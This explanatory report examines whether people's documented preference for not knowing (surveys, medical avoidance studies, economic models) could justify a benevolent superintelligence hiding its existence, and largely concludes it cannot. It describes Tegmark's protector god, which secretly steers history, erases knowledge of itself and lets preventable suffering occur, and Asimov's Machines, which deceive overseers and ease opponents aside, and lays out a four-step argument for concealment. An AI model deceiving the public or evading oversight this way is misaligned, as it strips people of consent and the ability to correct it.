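# Whether people's preference for not knowing would justify concealing a guardian superintelligence

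## The claim about a hidden guardian and the argument for it

People sometimes decline information that matters to them. Some people at risk of an inherited disease refuse to be tested for it, some expectant parents ask not to be told the baby's sex, and medical law in many countries protects patients who would rather not learn their genetic results. A separate and much more speculative literature, part of it science fiction, describes guardians, meaning benevolent superintelligences (artificial intelligences far more capable than any human) that protect or guide humanity. This report concerns guardians that hide.

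The endorsement claim is that an informed public would approve of a guardian that hid its existence from them. The reasoning is that people who would rather not know when they will die might also rather not know that a machine is steering history.

### The protector god and the Machines

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a dozen ways the world might go once superintelligence is within reach. In one of them, the protector god scenario, a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI monitors all human activity and improves people's lives through nudges too small to notice. It intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists. In the 1930s, such an AI might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looks like luck, or give someone the idea for a useful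 invention while they sleep. This scenario could come about if a team of developers handed control to their AI, which later went into hiding and erased people's knowledge of it.

Tegmark explains why the guardian hides by comparing it with the benevolent dictator, another of his twelve scenarios. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2017), says that everybody under the dictator knows the AI runs society. The dictator meets every material need, and many of its subjects find their lives pleasant but pointless. Nobody has much reason to do science, because the AI has already done it, and everyone knows that any remaining challenge is only entertainment. Tegmark explains the difference between the two scenarios with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The dictator flawlessly meets basic needs, such as food and safety, while the protector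 god tries to give people the feeling that their lives have meaning and purpose. That feeling depends on a belief that human choices decide how things turn out. Disclosure would undermine the belief, so a guardian that wants to preserve the feeling has to hide.

Tegmark says that to stay hidden, the AI must let some preventable suffering happen, because a world without any would give it away. He compares this to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who knew in advance about German submarine attacks on Allied convoys but intervened in only a fraction of the cases to protect their secret. People would also live with much worse technology than the AI has, since it can pass on only what humans are able to reinvent and understand, and it might slow human progress further to stay undetected. Tegmark's answer to the problem of suffering is that perceived freedom makes humans happier overall.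 This is a claim about welfare, while the endorsement claim answers the separate question of whether people would agree to the arrangement.

"The Evitable Conflict", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), describes an older case of a guardian that is only partly hidden. Four computers, called the Machines, run the world's economy. Everyone knows they exist, and nearly everyone follows their advice because it works, but the public does not know how far they steer events. Small faults have begun to appear, including a steel surplus, a canal two months behind schedule and trouble at a mercury mine. When Stephen Byerley, the world's chief administrator, asks one of the Machines to explain the steel discrepancy, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, infers that the faults are deliberate. She concludes that the Machines are easing members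 of an anti-Machine society out of positions where they could do damage, and that they decline to explain because the explanation would itself harm humanity.

Calvin gives two reasons why it would. The first, which is close to Tegmark's, is that people might be unhappy and their pride hurt if they learned that the Machines are directing humanity's future. The second is that the Machines may have concluded that humanity would do better in a quite different form of society, and people attached to the one they have would fight the change.

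The worry about resistance is hard to reconcile with the endorsement claim. If people who learned of the plan would fight it, an informed public would probably not approve of it. A defender can answer that Calvin's resisters would know about the plan without knowing why it is right, and so would not be informed in the relevant sense. That may be true, but then being "informed" has to include an understanding of humanity's ultimate good, which on Calvin's own account only the Machines have. The concealment also harms people in the story. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time, and if Calvin is right, he was very probably telling the truth. Nobody believes him, and he quits rather than accept a lesser post.

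### The argument in four steps

Reasons for a guardian to hide are not yet reasons to think the public would consent. The research on refusing information might supply those, by way of an argument in four steps:

1. People often choose not to know facts that matter to them.
2. A guardian's existence is a fact of that kind.
3. The wish not to know would survive full information.
4. That wish licenses keeping everyone unaware.

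There is good evidence for step 1. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) asked representative samples in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions. Large majorities did not want the answers to the gloomy ones, such as when they would die or whether a new marriage would end in divorce. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of work in economics and psychology, describes similar behavior. Investors stop looking at their portfolios when the market is down, and some experimental subjects gave up money to avoid receiving a test result. The review also treats the pleasure or distress that beliefs give people as a legitimate part of their welfare. Step 1 can therefore present some of these refusals as reasonable rather than as a common weakness.

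The case for step 2 rests on how the knowledge would affect the person who had it. A guardian's existence would matter to everyone, but knowing about it would be useless, at least with an AI as powerful as Tegmark's, because no one could act on the knowledge to improve the outcome. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero note that people avoid bad news particularly when they cannot prevent the event. Knowledge of a guardian might also spoil something. Many respondents who imagined watching a recorded football match did not want a friend to tell them the result, and living in the belief that human effort settles the outcome is a bit like watching that match. Of the ten questions, the closest to one about a guardian was whether there is life after death, and about half of respondents preferred not to find out.

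Step 3 deals with the suspicion that people refuse information because they misunderstand it. Others have much less reason to honour a wish that would vanish once the person understood what was at stake. But some refusals clearly do not come from misunderstanding. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, must have understood genetic information better than almost anyone. Yet he let scientists sequence his genome only on the condition that they delete one gene, which indicates the risk of Alzheimer's disease, from the published sequence and not reveal it to him.

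This is harder to apply to a guardian. Watson could know everything about the gene except which variant he carried, but someone with full information about a guardian already knows that it exists, so it is too late for them to choose not to know. The step therefore has to concern either a wish people state in advance, about a guardian that might or might not exist, or a judgement in hindsight that they would have been better off not knowing. The two could differ, because a person might decline the news beforehand and still be furious, on finding out, that nobody had told them.

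Step 4 infers from people's wish not to know about the guardian that concealing it is permissible. Medicine offers a partial precedent in the right not to know, which is a person's claim that others should respect their wish not to receive information about their own health or genes. A doctor who honours this right has to keep quiet, so one person's preference not to know can give someone else a duty of silence. A defender of step 4 extends that duty to the guardian.

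The defender then extends the argument to everyone because of the kind of secret involved. A guardian's existence would be a public secret, meaning a fact that someone withholds from everyone at once, so that no member of the public can choose to learn it. If the guardian told only the people who wanted to know, they would eventually tell the others. It also could not ask people what they would prefer, because the question would reveal that it exists. The defender concludes that if one policy has to cover everyone, it should be the one most people would choose if they were informed.

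On the rival own-information reading, the evidence supports only a person's choice about information concerning that person. This reading is compatible with people often refusing to know, and often having good reason to. Watson's refusal covered his own gene. It gave him no say over whether anyone else could learn about theirs, and it did not entitle the laboratory to hide the gene's existence from the world. Some of the survey questions fit this wording poorly, since a football result does not concern any one viewer. But a friend who keeps quiet about the score keeps it only from the person who asked not to hear it, and everybody else can look it up. By the same logic, a guardian could at most stay silent towards people who had asked it to.

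Tegmark's Bletchley Park comparison gives this reading some extra support. If the guardian lets some people suffer so that it can stay hidden, those people have an interest in whether it is kept secret, and a neighbour's wish for peace of mind does not obviously override that interest.

### What the term "deliberate ignorance" leaves out

How far the evidence applies depends partly on what the researchers set out to measure. Information avoidance is any behaviour that prevents or delays learning available but possibly unwanted information. Deliberate ignorance is narrower. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero define it as choosing not to know something even when the information is free and the person cares about the answer. The first condition rules out cost as the reason, and the second rules out indifference. Someone with no interest in classic car auctions who never learns the results is not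 deliberately ignorant of them.

They represent this using only questions that already interest a person, *N* in total. The person does not know the answers to *Ni* of these questions, and does not want to know the answers to *Ndi* of those *Ni*. Deliberate ignorance exists when *Ndi* is greater than zero.

That starting point matters because there are two ways of not knowing something. A known unknown is a question a person is aware of but cannot answer, such as when they will die. An unknown unknown is a fact a person has never thought to ask about. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero limit deliberate ignorance to known unknowns. Similarly, what Golman and colleagues call active information avoidance requires the person to be aware that the information is available. They write that avoiding information one does not know about is "hardly a choice".

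This puts the burden of proof on anyone defending step 2. A completely hidden guardian is an unknown unknown. It is not among a person's *N* questions, so it cannot be one of the *Ndi*, and findings about the *Ndi* do not apply to it directly. A defender can reply that people have long wondered whether some higher power watches over them. In Tegmark's scenario many people doubt the AI exists, so they must have already come across the idea. On that view the guardian is a known unknown, at least in outline.

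The reply has some force, but it needs evidence. An expectant parent who declines to hear the baby's sex knows the possible answers and knows that the doctor has the right one, while someone who vaguely wonders about a higher power knows neither. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also caution that their results are an existence proof only for the ten events they studied, so the results can't be extended to a guardian just because it resembles one of those events.

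Step 4 is harder to defend, because concealment falls outside the definition of deliberate ignorance. To choose ignorance, a person must be able to choose knowledge instead. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero give the example of a patient whose physician does not disclose a cancer diagnosis. The patient is ignorant, but not deliberately. They also separate their subject from agnotology, the study of how outside parties produce ignorance, sometimes against people's will, such as the tobacco industry's effort to keep people unaware of the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A public that doesn't know about a guardian because the guardian hides from it belongs with the patient and the smokers in this classification, however kind the guardian's motives.

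The definition limits the evidence the defender can use, although it does not settle the ethical question. The physician may have had good grounds for silence, and a benevolent guardian does not have a cigarette company's motives. But the people who told interviewers that they did not want to know when they would die had been asked, and could have said yes. A guardian that keeps itself secret prevents people from being asked whether they want to know about it. The majorities cited in step 1 therefore cannot also support step 4, which needs a separate argument about what a guardian may hide from people who never had the chance to refuse.

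## How often people choose not to know

Step 1 of the argument is that people often choose not to know facts that matter to them. The share who do so is nine in ten in some studies and three in ten in others. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as a refusal.

### Ten questions in Germany and Spain

The highest figures come from the surveys by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero. Interviewers visited 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain at home. Each sample matched the country's population in age, gender, region and size of settlement. Five of the ten questions were about death and divorce, and most of the others were about things that people might enjoy as a surprise. The table gives the share of people who said they would not want to know.

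| Would you want to know... | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| today, when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| today, from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| today, when you will die? | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| today, from what cause you will die? | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| today, as a newlywed, whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| from a friend, how the football match you are watching on video ended? | 76.9% | 70.4% |
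| in advance, what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| whether the sapphire you bought for 2,000 euros is genuine? | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% | 34.7% |

Some of the people who didn't say no were undecided. A third of Germans were uncertain whether they wanted to know their Christmas presents, and 16% would leave the question about the baby to their partner. Fewer Germans were uncertain about learning the date of their own death (8%), and 4% wanted to know it.

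Only 1.1% of Germans and 0.6% of Spaniards wanted to know the answer to every question. These figures are less striking than they seem, because adding questions to the list can only lower them. Someone who wants to know everything about their own death is still excluded if they don't want to hear the result of a football match before watching it.

Nobody has a complete list of life's important questions to sample from, so Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked events that seemed likely to produce deliberate ignorance. They left out events where knowing could only be good, such as next week's winning lottery numbers. This is a sensible way to find the behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of how common it is overall. The sapphire question also doesn't fit well with their own definition, which requires the information to be free or nearly so. The test costs 50 euros and the buyer can't return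 the stone, so some of those who declined may just have been saving their money.

Among Germans, wanting to know when one will die correlated strongly with wanting to know the cause (0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation). It correlated only weakly with wanting to know about an afterlife, at 0.16 in Germany and 0.12 in Spain. We can therefore infer very little about what people would want to know on other subjects from their refusal to learn their date of death. This weakens any argument for concealing a guardian superintelligence that starts from the near-unanimous answers about death.

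### The afterlife and a god-like entity

The question about life after death is the closest to one about a guardian. Answers were evenly split overall, but the two countries differed. In Germany, 56.9% did not want to know and 43.1% did, while in Spain a majority wanted to know. The published results for this question contain no "uncertain" answers, so people without a firm view probably had to choose one answer or the other.

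If people's answers about the afterlife were a fair guide to whether they would want to know about a guardian, step 4's majority rule would require the guardian to hide from Germans and reveal itself to Spaniards.

Among people who attended no religious services in a month, 54% did not want to know whether there is an afterlife, compared with 36% of those who attended four or more. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's regret theory of deliberate ignorance does not explain this difference. Regular churchgoers may be more willing to find out because they expect a happy answer. In experiments reported in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) found that people are more inclined to acquire information when they expect good news. If that holds for guardians, it counts against the endorsement claim, because people who believed that any guardian would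 be kind might be keener to find out whether one exists.

A survey question from Germany comes closer still. In *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance*, Hertwig, Woike and Schupp (2021) put 13 scenarios to a roughly representative sample in home interviews for the German Socio-Economic Panel, and analysed the answers of 1,910 people aged 21 and over. In one scenario, science would soon be able to determine conclusively whether a god-like entity exists. About 53% of men and 55% of women preferred not to know.

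This is probably the best piece of evidence for linking step 1 to step 2, because it concerns the existence of a being far more powerful than humans, and the answer would give people no obvious way to improve anything. But the majority is slim, and the 46% who wanted the answer could look it up, as with the football result.

### Refusals in medicine

Medical studies of real tests and illnesses have found lower figures. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six datasets from an American health survey, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. It estimates that 30% of people avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 41% for Alzheimer's disease, 40% for Huntington's disease (an inherited and incurable brain disease), 32% for HIV, 29% for cancer and 24% for diabetes.

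The ranking is uncertain. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with 251 participants in total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 80.7%. The intervals for Huntington's disease (26% to 55%) and diabetes (13% to 36%) overlap.

The total of more than half a million participants is also a bit misleading. A single American study of HIV testing supplied 366,280 of them, or about 65%, so the total does not mean that there is a lot of evidence about each disease. That study does not dominate the 30% average, however, because Offer and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate differs between studies and so limits the weight of the largest one.

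Their broad definition of avoidance includes general avoidance of information, saying one would probably avoid it, staying away from doctors, refusing a test, and failing to return for a result. Someone who never comes back for an HIV result may dread the answer or may have been unable to get time off work, and only dread would make it deliberate ignorance. People with health insurance avoided information slightly less than people without it (a correlation of −0.13), which suggests that cost explains some of the behaviour.

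The strongest predictors were people's thoughts and feelings about their situation. Avoidance was more common among people who expected stigma (0.36) or felt overloaded with information (0.26). It was less common among people who felt able to manage their own health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). Gender, race, ethnicity and how threatening people found the illness did not predict avoidance.

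The finding on trust matters most for the endorsement claim. People who trust doctors more are more willing to hear what doctors have to tell them. Some of the refusals behind step 1 therefore come from people who are wary of the institution holding the information. It would be odd to count their refusals as support for a hidden authority with far more power over them than any hospital has.

The link between low trust and avoiding information shouldn't carry too much weight here. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research, *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, lists low trust as one of the main reasons for avoidance, but the underlying data are correlations from mostly observational studies. These correlations ranged from about zero in some studies to −0.73 in others. Trust in doctors may also be a poor guide to how people would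 feel about a superintelligence.

### What people say and what they do

The surveys in Germany and Spain asked hypothetical questions, which measure what people think they would want. Some of the medical studies recorded what people intended to do about a test they might really be offered, and others recorded what people did. People's answers can differ from their actions, because telling an interviewer that they would rather not know doesn't commit them to anything.

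Hypothetical answers about learning the sex of an unborn child agree fairly well with parents' real choices. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero compare their results with two hospital surveys. In Boston, 42% of parents interviewed just before an ultrasound did not want to know. In the Netherlands, 31% of women attending for amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, did not want to know, and 45% of those who already had a child reported that they had chosen not to know the last time. The hypothetical answers, 40% in Germany and 35% in Spain, fall within that range. Hypothetical refusals to read a secret police file also have a real counterpart. In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, Hertwig and Ellerbrock document that many people have declined to read the files kept on citizens by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Answers about learning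 the date of one's death can't be checked against real choices, because nobody can offer that information.

The interviewers in Germany and Spain also asked men about DNA paternity tests, and Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero published those answers separately in 2024. Among men without children, 38% in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would have a child of theirs tested. Only about 4% of fathers in either country said they had done so.

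The 4% figure looks reliable as a measure of how many fathers have ordered a test, but the remaining 96% probably overstates how many are deliberately ignorant. A father who has never ordered a test may never have thought about it, or he may have no doubts. Respondents guessed that 10% of fathers in Germany and 20% in Spain are wrong about being the biological parent, but a man can easily believe that about other families and not about his own. The law may also deter some fathers who want to know, since testing in secret is illegal in Germany and most of the childless men who said they would test did not plan to tell their partners.

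Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020), in *Measuring Information Preferences*, more directly compared what people say they want to know with what they choose to find out. They built a questionnaire of 13 items, most of them short scenarios in which the information might hurt but could improve later decisions. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, participants refused the information in about 32% of their answers. In a later study with 1,459 participants, the researchers also offered links to real websites, including one that assesses the risk of burnout and one that estimates personality traits from a photograph.

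More people turned down the links than the questionnaire would suggest. No item drew more than 44% refusals in that sample, but 65% to 87% of participants declined the link they were offered in the first round, depending on the topic. In a second round two weeks later, 37% to 71% declined. People's scores predicted their choices to some extent. Each additional point on the four-point scale, where higher scores mean a stronger wish to know, raised the odds of accepting a link by about 83%.

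The higher figures record real choices, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, because observed refusals can include indifference and inconvenience, which the definition of deliberate ignorance excludes. Following a link takes time, and many people may not care about an algorithm's assessment of their face. A hypothetical question can rule out both reasons by stipulation, but it can't show what the person would actually do.

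The wish not to know can also change over time. When Ho and colleagues gave 499 people the same questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, so people were fairly consistent but far from fixed. The change may be larger over a lifetime. In Germany, Hertwig and colleagues found that the share of scenarios in which a person preferred not to know rose by 0.28 percentage points per year of age, which puts a 70-year-old about 11 points above a 30-year-old. They interviewed each person only once, so this could be a difference between generations rather than an effect of ageing. But in the medical studies that Offer and colleagues combined, older people avoided information very slightly less than younger ones. If the German pattern does come from ageing, a guardian that stayed hidden for decades could not rely on one answer from each person.

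### When the answer is useful

Several of these results suggest that people refuse information less often when they can use it to improve the outcome. In the medical ranking, refusal was lowest for diabetes, which patients can manage, and highest for two incurable diseases. In the German survey by Hertwig and colleagues, about 53% preferred not to know whether they carried a mutation for an incurable disease, compared with about 42% for a free genetic test covering heart disease, type 2 diabetes and several other illnesses.

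Answers to two questions about expensive purchases show a similar contrast. Nearly half of Germans would not test the sapphire, which they could not return. Only 21% would turn down an expert friend's free opinion on whether an antique statue was authentic, in a scenario that did not rule out a refund. The difference in price may explain part of the gap.

Refusal rates vary most when the information is about death. Around 90% of Germans did not want to know their exact date of death. When Ho and colleagues described a doctor who could estimate the patient's life expectancy at a routine check-up, between 21% and 44% declined, depending on the sample. A doctor's estimate is vaguer and less frightening than a date, and it comes when the patient might still change something. But Ho's participants were American internet users, while the Germans were interviewed at home, so the difference can't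 all be attributed to the estimate's usefulness.

None of these comparisons comes from an experiment that varied only the usefulness of the information, and some results point the other way. Only about 20% of participants in Ho and colleagues' studies declined to learn whether they had a high risk of Alzheimer's disease, which they could do little about. About half in the first study did not want to know how much they would have earned from a different retirement fund, although the answer could help them invest better. Nine in ten people did not want to know when their partner would die, although knowing would help a couple decide how much to save and how to spend their time, even if it would not prevent the death.

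For step 1, the evidence supports the claims that the wish not to know is common, that its frequency depends heavily on the question, and that it tends to weaken when people can use the answer. The last of these gives some support to step 2, which treats a guardian's existence as something nobody could act on. But Golman and colleagues found in their 2021 experiments that people want information more when it seems more important, even if it has no bearing on any decision, and a guardian's existence would be about as important as a fact can be. Germans split almost evenly on whether they would want to know about the god-like entity, which is similarly important and about as hard to act on.

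## Why people choose not to know

Step 2 of the argument treats a guardian's existence as the kind of fact people decline to learn. Whether that is right depends on why they decline. One person may dread bad news, another may enjoy surprises, and a third may not want to feel obliged to help a stranger. All three can give an interviewer the same answer, but their reasons may not all apply to a guardian. Economists and psychologists usually explain these reasons by starting from a standard result that implies nobody should ever need to turn down free information.

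### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose someone does not know which of several states of the world is the true one. They give each state *i* a probability *pᵢ*, and they have to choose an action *a*, which brings them utility *u*(*a*, *i*) if *i* turns out to be true. The value of learning the true state before choosing is

*V* = Σᵢ *pᵢ* · maxₐ *u*(*a*, *i*) − maxₐ Σᵢ *pᵢ* · *u*(*a*, *i*)

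The first term is their expected utility if they learn the state and then pick the best action for it. The second is their expected utility if they have to pick one action without knowing the state. *V* is never negative, because after learning the state they can still take the action they would have picked without knowing it. They can therefore do at least as well in every state, and so on average.

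For example, a walker might think there is an even chance of rain. Taking an umbrella gives a utility of 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home gives 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages 5. Without a forecast, the walker takes the umbrella and gets 6. With a perfect forecast, they take it only on wet days and get 8 on average, so the forecast is worth 2.

If the same action is best in every state, *V* is zero and the information is useless. But Golman and colleagues point out in their 2017 review that, on standard assumptions, a person can ignore useless information without being worse off. This leaves a gap in step 2. If knowing about a guardian is useless, people have one less reason to want to know, but they don't yet have a reason to refuse. If they would refuse, they must have some other motive.

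The result depends on several assumptions. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues explain why people refuse information by dropping these assumptions in turn. The person's utility must depend on what happens to them, not on what they believe will happen. They must weigh outcomes by their probabilities. If the information is imperfect, like a test that is sometimes wrong, they must know how reliable it is. They must be able to take it in without effort and ignore it when it doesn't help. Finally, they must be deciding alone, so that nobody else behaves differently because they know. This last condition excludes bargaining, blame, and news that reaches a whole group at once, which can leave everyone worse off.

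### Fear and hope

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress a person feels now from beliefs about the future. It contradicts the assumption that only outcomes matter. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) added these feelings to expected utility theory. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) applied the idea to patients, whose beliefs about their future health affect how they feel today. A test result can therefore distress someone even if it changes nothing else.

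Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of carrying an inherited disease. In this example, with invented numbers, she feels no distress if she is sure she is healthy, 10 units if she thinks the odds are even, and 40 if she is sure she will fall ill. Without a test, her distress stays at 10. With a test, it has an even chance of becoming 0 or 40, which averages 20. If there is no treatment, the test therefore adds 10 units of distress on average and brings her no benefit.

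Now suppose a treatment becomes available, but only to people who have tested positive. She has a 50% chance of needing it, so taking the test gains her, on average, half of what the treatment is worth to someone who is ill.

| Benefit of treatment to someone ill | Average gain from treatment | Average extra distress from testing | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0 | 10 | −10 |
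| 12 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

She refuses the test unless the treatment is worth more than 20 units. If the treatment also makes a positive result less frightening, so that it causes 30 units of distress instead of 40, the threshold falls to 10.

Her refusal depends on how her distress rises with risk. If it rose in proportion, she would feel 20 units of distress at a 50% risk, and the test would leave her average distress unchanged. She refuses because hope keeps her distress below 20 at that risk, so a bad result would increase it more than a good result would reduce it.

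In Kőszegi's model, anxiety never keeps patients from seeing a doctor about small problems. Golman and colleagues add that these patients are most reluctant to seek a diagnosis when the possible illness is serious, and do not avoid news about conditions they know to be perfectly treatable. This fits the rough pattern in the medical studies, where refusal was lower for diabetes than for incurable brain diseases.

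An experiment that Golman and colleagues describe comes closer to isolating dread. Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder virus, and 16% did so for the sexually transmitted one, which most participants saw as more serious. These people can't have been saving money or effort, since by refusing they lost both the information and the $10.

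Anxiety can also push people to seek information. *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* (Shani and Zeelenberg, 2026) reviews research in which people seek out distressing and useless facts because uncertainty bothers them more than the facts do. Someone who already suspects that a guardian is steering events might prefer to have it confirmed.

Models of dread also differ on what an untested person believes. In some, the woman at risk keeps her estimate at 50% until she learns more, so she is uncertain but not mistaken. In others, which Trimmer and colleagues contrast with these, she can persuade herself that her risk is lower, and a test would end the self-deception. The difference matters for step 3. If she understands her odds and still declines the test, she prefers not to know even when fully informed. But if she declines so that she can go on believing she is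 safe, explaining the odds to her may remove the benefit she was getting from ignorance.

A third kind of model, from Golman and Loewenstein, concerns attention. Bad news hurts because it makes people think more about something unpleasant. Trimmer and colleagues work through the case of an HIV test, where a person with probability *p* of infection declines if

*p* · *m* + *w* · *H*(*p*) < (*w*⁺ − *w*) · *p* · *d*

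Here *m* is how much medicine would help someone infected, *H*(*p*) measures uncertainty, and *d* is how unpleasant it is to think about being infected. *w* is how much attention the person already gives the question, and it rises to *w*⁺ after a positive result. The left side is the usefulness of the answer plus the satisfaction of curiosity, and the right side is the pain of the extra attention. A person who rarely thinks about HIV may refuse the test but accept it once something makes the question hard to ignore, because refusing no longer keeps it out of mind.

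If people's attitudes to a guardian work like this, step 3 is somewhat weaker. Most people give the possibility of a hidden guardian very little thought, and under the model, that is when they refuse to know. Informing them properly would mean getting them to take the possibility seriously, which could by itself make them want to know.

### Regret

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusal to know without using probabilities. In their theory, a person imagines each possible answer and asks how much better or worse they would feel knowing it than staying ignorant, so staying ignorant has a value of zero. For each answer, the regret of a choice is how far its value falls below that of the better choice. The person then follows the minimax rule and chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smaller.

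Their example is about learning when one will die. An older person worried about an early death might value the three possible answers at −50 (an early death), 0 (a roughly average lifespan) and +20 (a long life).

| | Early death | About average | Long life | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of knowing | −50 | 0 | +20 | |
| Regret after asking | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Regret after declining | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

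Asking could lead to a regret of 50 and declining to a regret of at most 20, so this person declines. A 20-year-old, to whom all the dates seem remote, might value the same answers at −10, 0 and +10. The largest regret is then 10 either way, so the rule favours neither choice. The theory thus accounts for people becoming less willing to know as an event gets closer.

The minimax rule leads to a different choice from the standard theory when the bad outcome is unlikely. Suppose the older person has a 10% chance of an early death, a 40% chance of an average lifespan and a 50% chance of a long one. Knowing is worth +5 on average, so someone who weighed the answers by their probabilities would ask. Someone following the minimax rule would decline, even if the chance of an early death were one in a thousand.

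Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero tested the rule's predictions rather than the rule itself, because they did not measure how much people valued each answer. People who declined to know were more risk-averse and more often held life and legal insurance. That is consistent with the theory, but another explanation might be that cautious people find bad news more upsetting.

The theory also assumes that the person eventually finds out what they passed up, a condition that matters for a guardian. In experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues, which Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero describe, 70% of participants chose the safer of two gambles when they would learn only how the safer one turned out. When they would learn only how the riskier one turned out, 60% chose the riskier one. People seem to care about whether they will discover a mistake as well as about making one.

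### Suspense and surprise

Expectant parents who decline to hear the baby's sex do so because they enjoy the wait and the surprise at the end. Dread can't explain their choice, since most of them would presumably be happy with either answer. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero fit this into the same theory by changing what counts as the downside of knowing. For the date of one's death the downside is distress, and for the score of a recorded football match it is the loss of suspense. A fan may therefore not want to hear the score even if their team won.

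This motive violates the same assumption as dread, because the fan's enjoyment depends on what they believe while the match is on. But people with this motive only want to delay finding out. Readers of a murder mystery don't skip to the last page, but they would be annoyed if it were missing. An experiment by Zimmermann, which Golman and colleagues cite, found a milder preference for delay. About half of the participants chose to learn a lottery's outcome in pieces over a few days instead of getting the news early.

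### Avoiding obligation

Some people avoid information because it would oblige them to act. The standard experiment on this is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves, and the choice also determines what an anonymous partner gets. In the version where participants are told that taking $6 leaves the partner with $1, while taking $5 gives the partner $5 as well, many give up the extra dollar.

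In the other version, the partner's payments are hidden. They may be the same as before or swapped, so that taking $6 also gives the partner $5. The participant can find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without clicking. Dana and colleagues call the uncertainty "moral wiggle room". People who do not know that they are hurting anyone can take the extra dollar and still think of themselves as fair.

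The effect has held up well. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, and found that 40% avoided the information. About 39% of choices were altruistic when people could stay ignorant, compared with about 55% when they were told, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. Avoidance varied widely, though. Across 14 of the published studies, Grossman and Hua found rates of ignorance from 16% to 73%.

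Doctors can have similar motives. Trimmer and colleagues discuss urologists who recommend a blood test for prostate cancer to men without symptoms, although randomised studies have not shown that it reduces overall mortality, and the treatment that follows harms many men. Most urologists do not know the figures, which are easy to look up. One American doctor explained the evidence to a patient, who declined the test, developed advanced prostate cancer a few years later, and won the lawsuit that followed. In Germany the tests and follow-up procedures bring in about a quarter of the average urologist's earnings, so a urologist who read the studies might also have to choose between income and conscience.

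In these cases, choosing not to know can leave other people worse off. The partner gets $1, and the patient has surgery he may not need. They are therefore poor examples for showing that a wish not to know deserves respect.

### Inattention and confusion

Some participants may not click the button because they misunderstood the choice or didn't bother, rather than to protect their self-image. Vu and Leib, who explain the meta-analysis in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, accept that some failures to click were unintentional but argue that this can't explain all of them. People who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who received it automatically. They reason that the two groups would have behaved alike if only confusion, laziness or indifference kept people from clicking.

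This argument probably works against pure confusion but is weaker against indifference. Someone who plans to take the $6 whatever happens to the partner has no use for the information. If such people tend not to click, those who do will be more altruistic on average, even if nobody is looking for an excuse.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the role of self-image more directly, with 4,626 participants. Some played the usual game. Others made the same choice, but the payment that would have gone to them went to another stranger. This second group could not gain from selfishness and so needed no excuse, but many still did not look. In three online studies, 65% to 72% of participants avoided the information when their own money was at stake, compared with 52% to 55% when it was not. Among undergraduates, the figures were 62% and 41%. Exley and Kessler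 conclude that concern for self-image explains only 19% to 34% of the avoidance.

In further versions of the game, Exley and Kessler changed the payments so that participants never had to favour one person over another, and over 40% still did not look. When participants had to answer a separate question about whether to reveal the payments before choosing, avoidance dropped from 47% to 25% with their own money involved, and from 45% to 20% when the money went only to strangers. Because the drops were similar, shame at openly refusing to look is unlikely to explain them. Many of the original refusals seem to have come from people who had not thought much about the question.

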